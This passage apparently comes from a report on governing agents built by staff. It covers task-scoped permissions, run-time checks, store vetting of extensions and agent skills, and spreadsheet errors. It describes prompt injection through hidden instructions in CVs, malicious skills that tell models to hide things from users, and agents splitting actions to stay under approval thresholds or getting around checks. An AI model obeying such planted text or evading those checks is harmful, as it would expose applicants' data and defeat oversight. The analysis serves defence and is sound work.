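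Even an honest maker may not know how others will use the agent. The colleague in purchasing would truthfully answer no. Asking again whenever someone shares or copies the agent would help, but the recruiter can upload CVs to an already shared agent without sharing or copying it. So users would also need to know the rule, in a form as simple as "do not use a general agent to choose between people without asking first".

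### How many employers would become providers

If minor AI involvement were enough to make a use high-risk, many employers would become providers. CERRE warns that this could defeat the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. In the extreme case, every employer whose staff summarise a CV with an AI office assistant would need technical documentation and a conformity assessment. Most would probably ignore the rule or ban the assistant in their HR departments.

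A better threshold would depend on how much the output influences the decision about a person. The Commission's draft already uses this idea for work connected to a high-risk system, where a preparatory function can stay exempt only if it is separable and does not materially influence the individual case. Converting 400 CVs to one file format would be exempt, but ranking them would not. Summaries would remain difficult to classify, since their influence depends on whether the recruiter also reads the originals.

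The threshold can also be set too high. If only purpose-built tools counted, a recruiter who pasted the CVs into a chatbot one at a time and asked for a score could produce the same ranking as the agent, but the employer would avoid the duties. The employer would then have a reason to discourage staff from building agents, which at least have fixed instructions that a reviewer can read, and to tolerate improvised chats that nobody tests. A threshold based on influence would treat both methods alike, but to apply it the employer would have to know what its recruiters type into a chatbot.

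## The case for permissions granted task by task

A recruiter might paste 400 CVs into a chatbot, give them to the purchasing department's agent, or build a new agent to handle them. Because the work is the same in each case, supporters of task-level oversight would attach the controls to the work. For each request, software would give the agent only the permissions it needs, check each action before it takes effect, and withdraw the permissions when the work is finished.

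Supporters of task-by-task permissions argue that other reviews happen too early, because the model generates an agent's steps only while the agent runs. Product reviewers finish months before that, and agent reviewers finish before the agent's maker edits its instructions or the vendor replaces the model. A check on an e-mail just before it is sent can use the actual recipient and text. It works the same way whether a recruiter, a programmer or another agent built the agent sending it. It also works after a hidden instruction in a CV has misled the model, because the check is separate software that does not follow instructions in CVs.

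### An idea from the 1990s

Thomas and Sandhu argued in *Towards a task-based paradigm for flexible and adaptable access control* (1993) that software spread across several systems needed access control that went beyond individual users and files. They developed the idea in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)* (1997), which models permissions on signed paper forms. A sales clerk's signature on an order, for example, authorizes certain actions on that order for a limited time.

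An ordinary computer permission combines a subject (who), an object (what) and an action. In set notation, the permissions in force are a selection from all such combinations, P ⊆ S × O × A. If the recruiter may read personnel files, the system allows it any number of times and for any reason. Thomas and Sandhu added two more elements:

P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS

U limits how often and for how long the permission works. AS is the authorization step, the equivalent of one signature on one form. Each use lowers the number of uses left, and the system switches the permission off when none remain. The system can also put a step on hold, which suspends its permissions without cancelling them. Thomas and Sandhu, who were still building a prototype in 1997, warned that without such a mechanism permissions would probably stay on long after the work had ended.

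Most companies went on giving people permissions by role. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, describes this as a compromise, since setting an employee's access for every task was not feasible. An agent's tasks arrive as text that software can read, so Noyan argues that agents are the first users for whom task-by-task permissions are enforceable. That goes a little too far, because Thomas and Sandhu designed their model for workflow software, which also tracked the current task. The newer development is that software can now read one sentence of plain English describing a task and make a fair guess at what access the task needs.

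### How one task would run

In the recruiter's company, one vacancy could go through five steps:

1. **Admission.** The recruiter asks the agent to handle the applications for the vacancy. The platform checks that the recruiter may assign such work and records it as a task with its own number. A question about what one CV says remains a conversation and brings no new permissions.
2. **Permissions.** The task receives permission to read the 400 CVs, look up dates of employment for those 400 names, and send one e-mail to each of the 400 addresses.
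3. **Checks.** Before each action, software compares it with the company's rules and with what the agent has already done on this task.
4. **Approval.** The agent drafts ten invitations and 390 refusals, and the platform holds them until the recruiter approves them.
5. **Expiry.** The permissions lapse when the last e-mail has gone, or after a fixed time if the agent never finishes.

A CV with a hidden instruction that arrives a week later then reaches an agent that cannot look up or send anything.

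The recruiter's agent normally starts when an application arrives, without anyone asking it to. The company could treat each arrival as a small task with permission for one lookup, and leave the ranking and the e-mails to a final task that the recruiter starts. Task permissions would also solve much of the problem of borrowed access. If the personnel system accepts them, the agent no longer needs the recruiter's login to work in the background.

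### A rule for the recruiter's agent

Kaptein and colleagues give the third step a mathematical form. Each rule is a function that returns a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the next action would break the rule:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, including its registered purpose and owner. P is the path, or every step the agent has completed on this task, and s is the action it proposes to take next. Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. It holds facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which agents have read confidential data. The function must always return the same decision for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce it later.

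A rule for the recruiter's e-mails could have three cases:

- π = 0 if s is not an e-mail.
- π = 0 if s is an e-mail to an applicant in this task, P includes the recruiter's approval of it, and neither P nor Σ shows that the agent has received anything from the personnel file of someone who did not apply.
- π = 1 otherwise.

Suppose text in a CV causes the agent to look up the finance staff's home addresses. The task's permissions should stop the lookup. If they fail, the rule returns 1 and the software blocks the e-mail. The rule also returns 1 if the agent searches for a surname and opens three strangers' files. The agent then can't send anything, even a correct invitation, and the recruiter has to restart the task.

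The pair of agents that pass data through a spreadsheet is harder to catch, because the mail agent's own path contains a spreadsheet row but no personnel file. The rule works only if Σ records that the other agent wrote that row after reading the files.

An ordinary permission is a special case of the same function that uses only A and the type of action and ignores the path. An instruction that forbids the agent from e-mailing strangers makes such an e-mail less likely but cannot stop it, so it is not a rule in this sense.

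When several rules apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores into the probability that the action breaks at least one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

The organisation then sets thresholds for allowing, pausing or blocking the action. The formula can mislead, because ten rules that each return a mild 0.1 give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65, which might block an action that no single rule would block. The multiplication also assumes that the rules are independent, although several rules about one e-mail will often respond to the same feature. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the scores in their own company's product measure severity and that nobody has calibrated them as probabilities. They expect most rules in practice to be plain yes-or-no tests like the one for the recruiter.

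### What researchers have measured

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) provides the most direct test of narrow permissions. Five small open models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, each with a malicious instruction planted in something the model had to read. Once a model had chosen its next action, the test sent the same request to a service under broad credentials and under three kinds of credentials limited to the task. Any difference in the outcome therefore came from the credentials and not from variation in the model's behavior between runs.

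Across all the runs, the models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks. Under the broad credentials, 1,649 of these were harmful actions that went through, which made up between 8.9% and 37.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Under the narrow credentials, no harmful action went through, and the service refused no permitted request.

A correctly built system had to score zero, because Hagverdiyev counts an action as harmful if it falls outside the task's permissions and the service carries it out, and the narrow credentials block exactly those actions. Researchers also wrote the permissions for each task by hand, which is the hard part in a real company. The experiment does show how often these models attempted actions outside the task's permissions, and that a limit outside the model can block those attempts. After a refusal, the models continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, depending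 on the model, but the test did not check whether they finished the user's task.

A smaller trial on AgentDojo, a public collection of agent tasks and attacks, is more independent because AgentDojo supplied the scoring. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with narrow ones. The agents completed the user's task in five runs with broad permissions and six with narrow ones, so the limits did not visibly reduce task completion, but the agents completed few tasks even with broad permissions.

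*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) tested run-time checks inside a working business application that manages clients and invoices. The system uses typed action contracts, each of which describes one action, such as updating a client's details, and states which inputs it needs, who may use it, how to check the inputs, and which of the application's own functions carries it out. The model can propose an action but cannot access the database directly. If a user asks to change John's phone number and there are three Johns, the contract returns all three names and waits for a choice.

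With every check on, the system completed 23 of 25 tasks and did nothing unsafe. With the main checks off, it completed 17 and twice changed the wrong client's records. The application's access controls could not have prevented those two errors, because the user was allowed to edit both clients' records. The recruiter's agent could make the same mistake when it looks up a common surname.

The lower completion rate without checks is the more surprising result. When a contract rejected an incomplete request, it listed the missing fields, so the model could ask for them. With validation switched off, the application received the incomplete request and returned only a general error, and the model guessed. But the evidence is thin, because Sohail and Haider ran each scenario once per configuration, in one application's test environment, with GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model. The contracts are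 also based on what the user is allowed to do and don't change from task to task, so the result supports checks at run time more than it supports permissions that expire.

### What is still mostly design

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) offers the most complete plan. One plane, or layer, decides whether an action may go ahead, and the other four carry out the decision in the network, the identity system, on the device and in the data store. Besides allowing or refusing an action, the deciding layer can pause it, send it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the action's details, defer it until a condition holds, or undo it afterwards. If one agent hands work to another, the second can use only permissions that every party in the chain holds.

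Tallam built and measured only the decision-making core, with a simulated agent and simulated layers around it. The core computed the right permissions in all 5,000 random chains of delegation. Each decision took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, so the check would add almost nothing to an agent's running time. The tests did not measure how many real attacks the whole design would stop or how much legitimate work it would block. On blocked work, Tallam cites results for a related defence, CaMeL. An agent using it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% with no defence.

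The AZOWL pilots are closer to the recruiter's five steps. *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes a platform that separates conversation from assigned work. Each accepted task gets an identifier and a lease, a time-limited claim that shows which runner (the program that runs the agent) currently owns the work. Each approval covers one action with one set of details.

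In the pilots, someone approved the delivery of a report, and the test then changed the address before the report went out. AZOWL sent nothing and asked for approval again. Hong compared it with an application built in LangGraph, a common agent toolkit, to meet the same requirements, and that application also sent nothing. The 28 runs therefore show that such a control is possible, but not that AZOWL has any advantage. Each condition ran once per system, the data were synthetic, and every protected write went to a mock service. Outside the pilots, Hong traced one real task from request to receipt on a deployed computer, where an agent read a list of eight assets.

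All these designs need a point at which to intervene. Tallam finds that agent software always exposes the moment just before a tool call, but rarely the moment when the model forms its plan. Some outside services give the customer only logs, which Kaptein and colleagues note are enough to detect a violation but not to prevent it. An agent that can write and run code may also find a way around the check. The claim that task-level control works in any product is therefore true only of products whose vendors let it intervene. The checking software can also fail. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that every agent stop if it does, which in the recruiter's company would stop the harmless ones as well.

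### Who decides what a task needs

Somebody has to write the rules, and the recruiter will not write them as functions of four variables. Kaptein and colleagues propose a library of templices in which a compliance officer picks a pattern, such as approval before external e-mail, and fills in the details. They advise running each new rule in a mode that records what it would block without blocking it. Sohail and Haider instead reuse the checks that the application already applies to people. Even with this approach, one contract that lacked a few default values caused five failures in a row before they corrected it.

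Templates still leave open which permissions a particular task should get. Noyan tried to automate that decision with a small language model, using 600 invented office tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. Noyan weighted the permissions by risk and measured how much of the weighted total each method removed, compared with an agent that held all 15. Limiting permissions by department removed 27.9%. Adding the model, which predicted what each task needed, raised this to 84.4%.

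The model also removed permissions that tasks needed. Of the 100 tasks set aside for testing, 21 lost at least one needed permission, and the 84.4% figure includes those mistaken removals as gains. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, removed needed permissions from only 11 tasks, but it granted more permissions that tasks did not need. Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for real use that included failing fewer than 10% of tasks in this way. No setting of either model met the whole standard. If every session on GenAI.mil were one such task, a 21% failure rate would leave 37,800 sessions a week without a permission they needed. Users who often hit this problem would soon learn to ask for more permissions than they need.

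An attacker could also try to influence the prediction by tampering with the description of the task. Noyan acknowledges that the model will then grant too much access. This matters for the recruiter's agent because a stranger's e-mail starts it. The software that sets the permissions should read the recruiter's instructions and ignore the e-mail.

Permissions are easiest to grant task by task when the request is exact. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a user asking an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Today, the user usually has to grant a much broader right to make transfers. The paper proposes treating the request itself as the authorization, which would cover that payment and leave no permission in place afterward.

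The request "Clear my inbox" doesn't specify which actions the agent may take. The assistant that declined nine job applications while clearing a manager's inbox was arguably doing what the manager had asked. Supporters of task-by-task permissions can reply that a vague request should get the least powerful permissions that fit it, which here are reading and sorting mail, and that the agent should ask before it sends or deletes anything. The assistant would then have asked the manager about the applications before rejecting anyone. Under this approach, people would have to answer more questions when it is unclear what a request permits.

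### Harm spread over many tasks

A stranger could misuse the recruiter's agent even if the agent never does anything outside its task. Suppose its replies mention the dates when an applicant previously worked for the company. The stranger applies under the names of 50 other people, and the agent looks up each name and replies to the address on the application. Every lookup is permitted, and every recipient has applied. Even if the recruiter has to approve each e-mail, none looks unusual on its own. The stranger can then use the replies to learn which of the 50 people used to work there, and when.

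The shared record Σ could help if it counted, for example, lookups across tasks or applications that come from similar addresses. The company would then have to keep a history after each task's permissions lapsed. That history would contain some of the sensitive data it is meant to protect, so it would need its own access rules. Someone would also have to identify the pattern in advance. Kaptein and colleagues assume that today's agents do not plan around the rules, but they call this assumption fragile. An agent with long-term memory might learn to keep every task just under the threshold.

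Tallam describes a support agent that needs approval for large refunds but could avoid it by issuing a series of small credits. The proposed solution requires approval for anything that gives a customer money, whichever tool the agent uses. This would catch the small credits, but a person would have to approve or reject every one.

Unfair ranking is harder still. If the agent marks down older applicants, each refusal goes to the right person, with the recruiter's approval, and the rule returns 0 every time. The pattern appears only when somebody compares the results for all 400. Tallam says that the architecture controls what an agent may do and does not improve its judgement. Permission to read only dates of employment would keep sick leave out of the ranking, but the agent still has to read the CVs, where graduation dates can reveal an applicant's age.

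### When approval becomes a habit

Several of these replies end with a person having to answer a question. Spending one minute reviewing each of GenAI.mil's 180,000 weekly sessions would take 3,000 hours a week, or 75 people working 40 hours each. One minute is enough to check a recipient but hardly enough to compare a CV with a job description. Spending five minutes on each session would require 375 reviewers.

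Requiring approval for only some tasks would reduce the number of reviewers needed. In Sohail and Haider's full system, a person had to step in on eight of the 25 tasks. At that rate, GenAI.mil would need 24 people to do one-minute reviews. The true rate might be lower, since Sohail and Haider chose many of their tasks to provoke errors. Users could also approve their own agents' actions without extra staff, but they have a reason to say yes because they want the work finished.

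Kaptein and colleagues list other weaknesses. A reviewer who faces a long history under time pressure may approve it without reading. An attacker can lead an agent to the approval request through steps that each look harmless. The damage may also occur before the agent asks for approval. For example, it may have opened three strangers' files before it asks to send an e-mail. Tallam likewise warns that requests with too little context turn approval into a rubber stamp, and treats the design of good requests as an unsolved problem. Neither paper measured how people respond to requests, so these are plausible arguments rather than findings.

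A second AI model could do some of the watching, but the UK's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

The recruiter would probably approve the e-mails in batches. Reading 400 e-mails at a minute each would take almost seven hours, and the recruiter built the agent to save that time. Approving ten invitations one by one, and then a single refusal text with a list of 390 names, might take a quarter of an hour. The recruiter would notice a strange invitation, but would be unlikely to notice that the best candidate was 212th on the refusal list.

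## What plugin and extension stores show about vetting additions

Software vendors were vetting other people's additions to their products long before tools for building AI agents existed. A company that approves Chrome is approving a browser that its staff can extend with ad blockers, password managers and AI assistants that Google did not write. Google opened a store for these extensions in 2011 and checks what publishers put in it. Other stores check business apps and AI tools. If these reviews work well, a company could reasonably expect a similar review to work on the agents its staff build.

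### How a store reviews an addition

A publisher submits an extension as a package, a single file that holds all its code. The package includes a manifest, which lists the extension's name, version and the permissions it needs. An extension cannot use the browser's more sensitive functions without the right permissions. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) explains that a malicious extension can steal passwords only if it has certain permissions, and that browsers keep extensions from directly reading each other's data.

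Google runs automated and manual checks before it publishes an extension, according to *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025). Under Google's policies, publishers must disclose what the extension does, request as few permissions as possible and not obscure the code. Publishers can later upload new versions, which browsers usually install automatically. Google can take an extension down if it finds a violation after publication. Since version 117, Chrome has also disabled installed extensions that are known to be malware.

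Registries of AI additions often check submissions less than plugin and extension stores do, or check them later. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), ClawHub, a public registry of skills for AI agents, scans skills after they are published. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that SkillsMP, which lists more than four million skill files, runs no scanner.

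### Four years of the Chrome Web Store

Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, crawled Google's store daily from March 2020 to March 2024 and collected 366,617 extensions in 902,532 versions. They also collected the labels Google gives to extensions it takes down, so they could distinguish takedowns from withdrawals by publishers. By the end, 52% of the extensions had left the store, and Google had taken down 79% of those.

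Google removes many extensions, but slowly. The median malware extension stayed in the store for 282 days after its publisher uploaded the offending version. For ordinary policy violations, the median was 743 days. Of the extensions Google took down, only 13% were removed within a month.

Extensions that Google rejects at submission never appear in the store, so the crawl could not count them, and its results don't show that the first review is useless. Many of the violations it did find were mild. In the largest groups of near-identical offenders, 83% of the extensions replaced the page that opens in a new tab, typically with themed wallpaper. Google labelled some of these as malware and others as policy violations, but Moreno and colleagues examined a sample and found no meaningful difference between the two. The 282-day figure therefore covers some fairly harmless software as well as real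 theft.

Google is harder to excuse for letting copies of extensions it had already judged and removed back into the store. The researchers built a tool that compares extensions by their code and behaviour, and it found 17,021 extensions still in the store that closely resembled ones Google had taken down. About 86% of them were republished copies or near-copies, and 11% came from publishers with known violations, whose accounts Google's policy is to suspend after repeated offences.

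A company could avoid this mistake fairly easily. Its platform stores every agent's instructions, so an administrator who blocks the recruiter's agent could search for similar instructions and find the three colleagues' copies.

### When an update replaces what reviewers saw

On 24 December 2024, an attacker tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven into giving up access to the firm's Chrome Web Store account. The attacker used the account to publish a malicious version of Cyberhaven's extension. Cyberhaven detected it late the next day and removed it within an hour. According to SC Media UK's *Phishing Attack Allowed Malicious Chrome Extension to be Published*, the malicious version had been live for about 24 hours and affected only browsers that auto-updated in that time.

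The malicious version stole cookies and session tokens, which can let an attacker access a website as the user without a password. Investigators then found the same code in at least 35 other extensions. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) put the total number of affected users at about 2.6 million.

A company that had carefully reviewed Cyberhaven's extension in November would have approved a different program from the one its staff were running on Christmas Day, even though the publisher, name and store page were the same. Some publishers make this kind of change deliberately. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) describes bait-and-switch updates as one technique used by malicious extensions that exploit interest in generative AI.

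After the attack on Cyberhaven's Chrome extension, RH-ISAC, a security body for retailers, recommended version pinning, in which a company keeps a version it has checked until it approves the next one (*Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions*). Pinning would have stopped the malicious update, but it also delays security patches. A short delay might be a better compromise, since a company that held back every update for three days would not have installed the malicious version.

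Fast removal helped here because Cyberhaven was watching its own extension. Few publishers of wallpaper are likely to be so attentive.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each connection gave Drift an OAuth token for the other system.

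Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, found that an attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its code, between March and June 2025, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce customers from 8 August until at least 18 August. They judged that the attacker mainly wanted passwords and access keys that customers had left in their records. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

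The attacker made requests with valid tokens that customers had issued on purpose, so even a perfect review of the app would have missed the theft. The attacker needed neither a flaw in Salesforce's core platform nor a malicious version of Drift.

Narrow permissions limited the damage. The attacker also stole tokens for Drift's e-mail integration, but these could open only the accounts that a customer had specifically connected. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found that the theft had exposed one e-mail account and had not affected its Salesforce data. Checking where requests came from might have helped too. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of internet addresses, while the attacker used others, including exit points of the anonymity network Tor. If the connected systems had accepted Drift's tokens only from the known addresses, most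 of the stolen tokens would probably have been useless.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed the app from its store. That cut off access for every Salesforce customer at once, which 700 separate administrators could hardly have done in a day. But the export had already run for at least ten days. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without telling them that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Removing an app from one store also does not cancel its access elsewhere. Google revoked Drift's e-mail tokens only after an investigation confirmed on 28 August that the attacker had those too.

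In September 2025 Salesforce began blocking most users from connecting apps that their organisation had not installed. People who had already authorised an app could mostly keep using it, according to Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025). The rule gives administrators more control over new apps, but it would not have protected customers who had knowingly connected Drift.

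### From ChatGPT plugins to skills

In 2023, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins, which let outside companies connect their services to the chatbot. *LLM Platform Security* (2023) was an early academic audit of these plugins. Its researchers drafted a list of possible attacks, compared it with real plugins and revised the list as they went. In 2024, OpenAI replaced plugins with custom GPTs, which users configure themselves.

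Custom GPTs are the closest thing in a large public store to the recruiter's agent. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shen and colleagues examined 755,297 of them and found 2,051 that broke OpenAI's policies, for example by leaking private data. That is fewer than three in a thousand, counting only the violations the researchers could detect.

Skills are riskier because they can include scripts, which run on the user's computer with the user's privileges. Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. An automatic search for suspicious patterns flagged 4,287 skills, which they ran in isolated test environments with fake passwords as bait. They then reviewed 762 by hand and judged 157 to be malicious, more than half of them from a single attacker. When Yang and colleagues checked the 157 again, they could confirm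 malicious intent in only 95, so even experts who read the same files disagree.

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a higher rate on ClawHub, confirming 627 of 66,157 skills, or about 1%, as malicious. All such counts may be too low. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) excluded 17% of the skills in its first crawl because their files were no longer available, and warns that malicious skills were probably more common among those.

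Registries act on reports. They took down all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues disclosed to them, but outsiders had to find those skills first. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already advertised security checks. Attackers also republish the same skill under new names and authors, according to *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), much as publishers do with Chrome extensions.

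### Why scanners have not settled the matter

Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that the ClawHub registry grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days in the spring of 2026. Users do little of the reviewing, since 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment. The registry therefore depends on its three scanners, which disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked.

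Xiong and Zhang had two people with security experience judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst flagged 22%. These rates come from a small pool of skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to the registry, so they may not hold for all of ClawHub.

Yang and colleagues got much better results from a different set of scanners, partly because they counted only deliberate attacks, not skills that were merely risky. The best scanner that any registry uses missed 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. A tool called skill-vetter, which no registry uses, missed 7.0% and wrongly flagged 6.3%.

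Even these error rates are a problem when malicious skills are rare. The table is based on Zhao and colleagues' finding of 627 malicious skills among 66,157 on ClawHub, and on the assumption that both scanners would be as accurate there as they were in the tests.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
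| Best one in use at a registry | 596 | 31 | 11,664 | 5% |
| skill-vetter | 583 | 44 | 4,128 | 12% |

A person who spent ten minutes reviewing each skill flagged by the first scanner would need about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. If the registry blocked every flagged skill without a human check, it would also block more than a sixth of its harmless skills.

Many false alarms occur because a scanner flags a sensitive action, such as reading a password, without checking whether the skill needs it. Yang and colleagues found that some scanners with fixed rules also treat the single word "ignore" as a sign of prompt injection. Such a scanner might flag the recruiter's agent for the sensible instruction to ignore gaps in employment.

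### Servers that change after listing

Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through this protocol, much as a connector does. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the protocol's official registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had more than one.

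About half of those 8,900 had changed what they advertised. Two in five had done so silently, for example by rewriting a description without changing any names. The silent changes included 370 servers that had kept their name but moved to a different host, so agents were now sending their requests to another machine. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

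The registry also does not record what each tool does. A server could offer a tool that looks up dates of employment and later change it to return the whole personnel file, without any change to the server's registry entry.

The servers' weaknesses were mostly ordinary security flaws. Kraishan's scanner searched the code of 14,353 servers and found no obvious case of tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model. After correction for false alarms, about 7.6% of the servers had a serious flaw, usually that they accepted connections without proper checks. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers that anyone could reach over the internet and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth to check who was connecting. Some of these may offer only public information, which needs no login. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one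 round of measurement had disappeared by the next, three days later.

A company that approves an MCP server only once may soon be relying on a server that has changed or disappeared. The company could record the host and tool descriptions at approval and block the server if either changes. But this would miss changes to the server's code that leave the host and descriptions the same.

### How far the comparison reaches

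Some differences between the recruiter's agent and a store item favour the company. A store deals with strangers, some of whom are criminals, whereas the company knows who the recruiter is, controls the recruiter's login and can usually assume that the recruiter means no harm. The company also runs the agent on its own platform, so it can switch off every user's access at once. An attacker who stole the recruiter's login could still edit the agent, as happened to Cyberhaven's extension, but most of the danger comes from mistakes and from what applicants put in their CVs.

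On the other hand, a store can review each new version before anyone installs it, because the publisher has to upload it first. The store can also compare it with the last version. When the recruiter edits a sentence and saves, three colleagues are then using a different agent that nobody has had a chance to review. A platform can allow for review by keeping shared agents fixed until the maker publishes a new version. Reviewers could then look at what changed, and the company could go back to the old version if the new one caused trouble.

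An extension or skill can contain a hostile program, while an agent limited to instructions and approved connectors cannot. That limit rules out some of the worst attacks, such as a calculator skill that Liu and colleagues found opening a hidden connection to an attacker's computer. But much of the danger in skills is in their text. More than half of the skills on ClawHub contain no executable code, according to *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), and 84% of the vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues labelled in malicious skills were in the instruction files.

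The 84% figure overstates the risk to the recruiter's company, because many of those instructions tell the agent to download and run a program, which the recruiter's agent cannot do. Attacks that steer the model itself, for example by telling it to hide something from the user, made up 33% of the vulnerabilities. That share is a better guide to what would still work against an agent that cannot run code. Connectors to personnel files and a mailbox are enough to make such an agent dangerous.

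The number of agents that users build is a reason not to copy the stores' vetting. Moreno and colleagues' collection grew by an average of 106 new extensions a day, and Google still took months to remove malware. ClawHub gained about 350 skills a day in the spring. On GenAI.mil, staff built more than 2,900 agents a day. Most of those will be harmless, but a company that reviewed agents as Google reviews extensions would have far more to review and far fewer reviewers.

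Store reviewers also look mainly for additions that harm the people who install them. Yang and colleagues, for example, count a skill as malicious only if its publisher designed it to compromise its user. An agent that marks applicants down for sick leave harms the applicants, who never installed it, and does what its user wants, or at least nothing the user would notice. Even the best malware scanner in these studies would not be expected to flag it.

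## What low-code tools show about letting staff build their own software

Plugin stores review software from strangers, but the recruiter is a colleague working in a product the company has already approved. Companies have long let staff build their own tools, first with spreadsheets and later with low-code platforms, where people assemble apps and automated workflows from menus and templates. People disagree about whether an organisation can govern what its staff build, and whether it can add controls afterwards.

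### What auditors find in spreadsheets

Auditors who look closely at working spreadsheets nearly always find mistakes. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) reports that Raymond Panko combined 13 studies from 1995 to 2004, in which 94% of 88 spreadsheets had at least one error.

Errors in single cells are much rarer. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) gives an average error rate of 3.9% of cells. But if a total depends on 100 cells and each independently has a 3.9% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.961¹⁰⁰, or 98%. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) reports a lower rate from an earlier audit, 0.8% to 1.8% of formulas. Even at 0.8%, the chance of at least one error in 100 cells is 55%.

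Many of these errors do no harm. Powell and colleagues audited another 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and discussed every suspicious cell with the person who built the spreadsheet. They identified 381 issues and confirmed 117 errors. Nine spreadsheets had no errors, and 47 of the errors changed no result, though the largest error was worth more than $100 million. The people who supplied the spreadsheets were volunteers who chose ones they understood well, so ordinary spreadsheets may be worse.

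After talking to the author, the auditors found that more than two-thirds of the errors they had suspected were not errors. A reviewer who reads the recruiter's agent without talking to the recruiter would probably misjudge a lot too.

Powell and colleagues also had the impression that companies did not put their best work into their riskiest spreadsheets. One of the best they saw scheduled nurses and doctors, where a mistake would cause little trouble. Some of the most confusing ones calculated a financial firm's taxes, which ran to billions of dollars. The people who built the spreadsheets most often blamed time pressure, and a recruiter with 400 applications to get through is also short of time.

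### Thirty years of the same mistakes

Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, classified 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026. Wrong formulas, typing mistakes and mishandled data caused 71 of them, and all three appear in every period. The collection contains only failures that reached the public, so it cannot show how common spreadsheet failures are.

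One of the cases resembles the recruiter's, and no security check of Excel would have prevented it. In 2023 a British recruitment office for anaesthetists combined interview scores in a badly organised Excel workbook, and as a result it rated every trainee anaesthetist in Wales "unappointable".

When staff leave, an organisation can also lose their knowledge of how to correct a tool's errors. An Australian racecourse kept the positions of its starting barriers in a spreadsheet that experienced staff knew to correct by hand. After they left, the course ran the 2026 Hobart Cup about 37 metres short. A company can quickly reassign the recruiter's agent, but the new owner may not know that the recruiter always checked the agent's refusals to former employees.

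Advice to users has often failed to prevent mistakes. In November 2023 Britain's data protection regulator told public bodies to stop releasing original spreadsheets in response to information requests, because hidden sheets can contain personal data. Thorne and Collins list several bodies that later made the same mistake, and recommend release procedures that stop staff from sending the original file.

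Changing the software can work better than advice. *Kale* (2026) tested a spreadsheet redesigned to prevent known mistakes. On tasks designed to expose these mistakes, people using an ordinary spreadsheet made four of the five kinds, at rates between 30% and 83%. In four of the seven combinations of task and mistake, the redesign eliminated errors that more than half of the people using the ordinary spreadsheet had made. But it also caused new errors for two participants when they sorted data, so even a safer tool needs testing with real users.

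### JPMorgan's spreadsheet and the bank supervisors

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on trades so large that the market nicknamed the trader the London Whale. Staff were using spreadsheets to run the bank's new value-at-risk model, which estimated how much a portfolio might lose over a set period.

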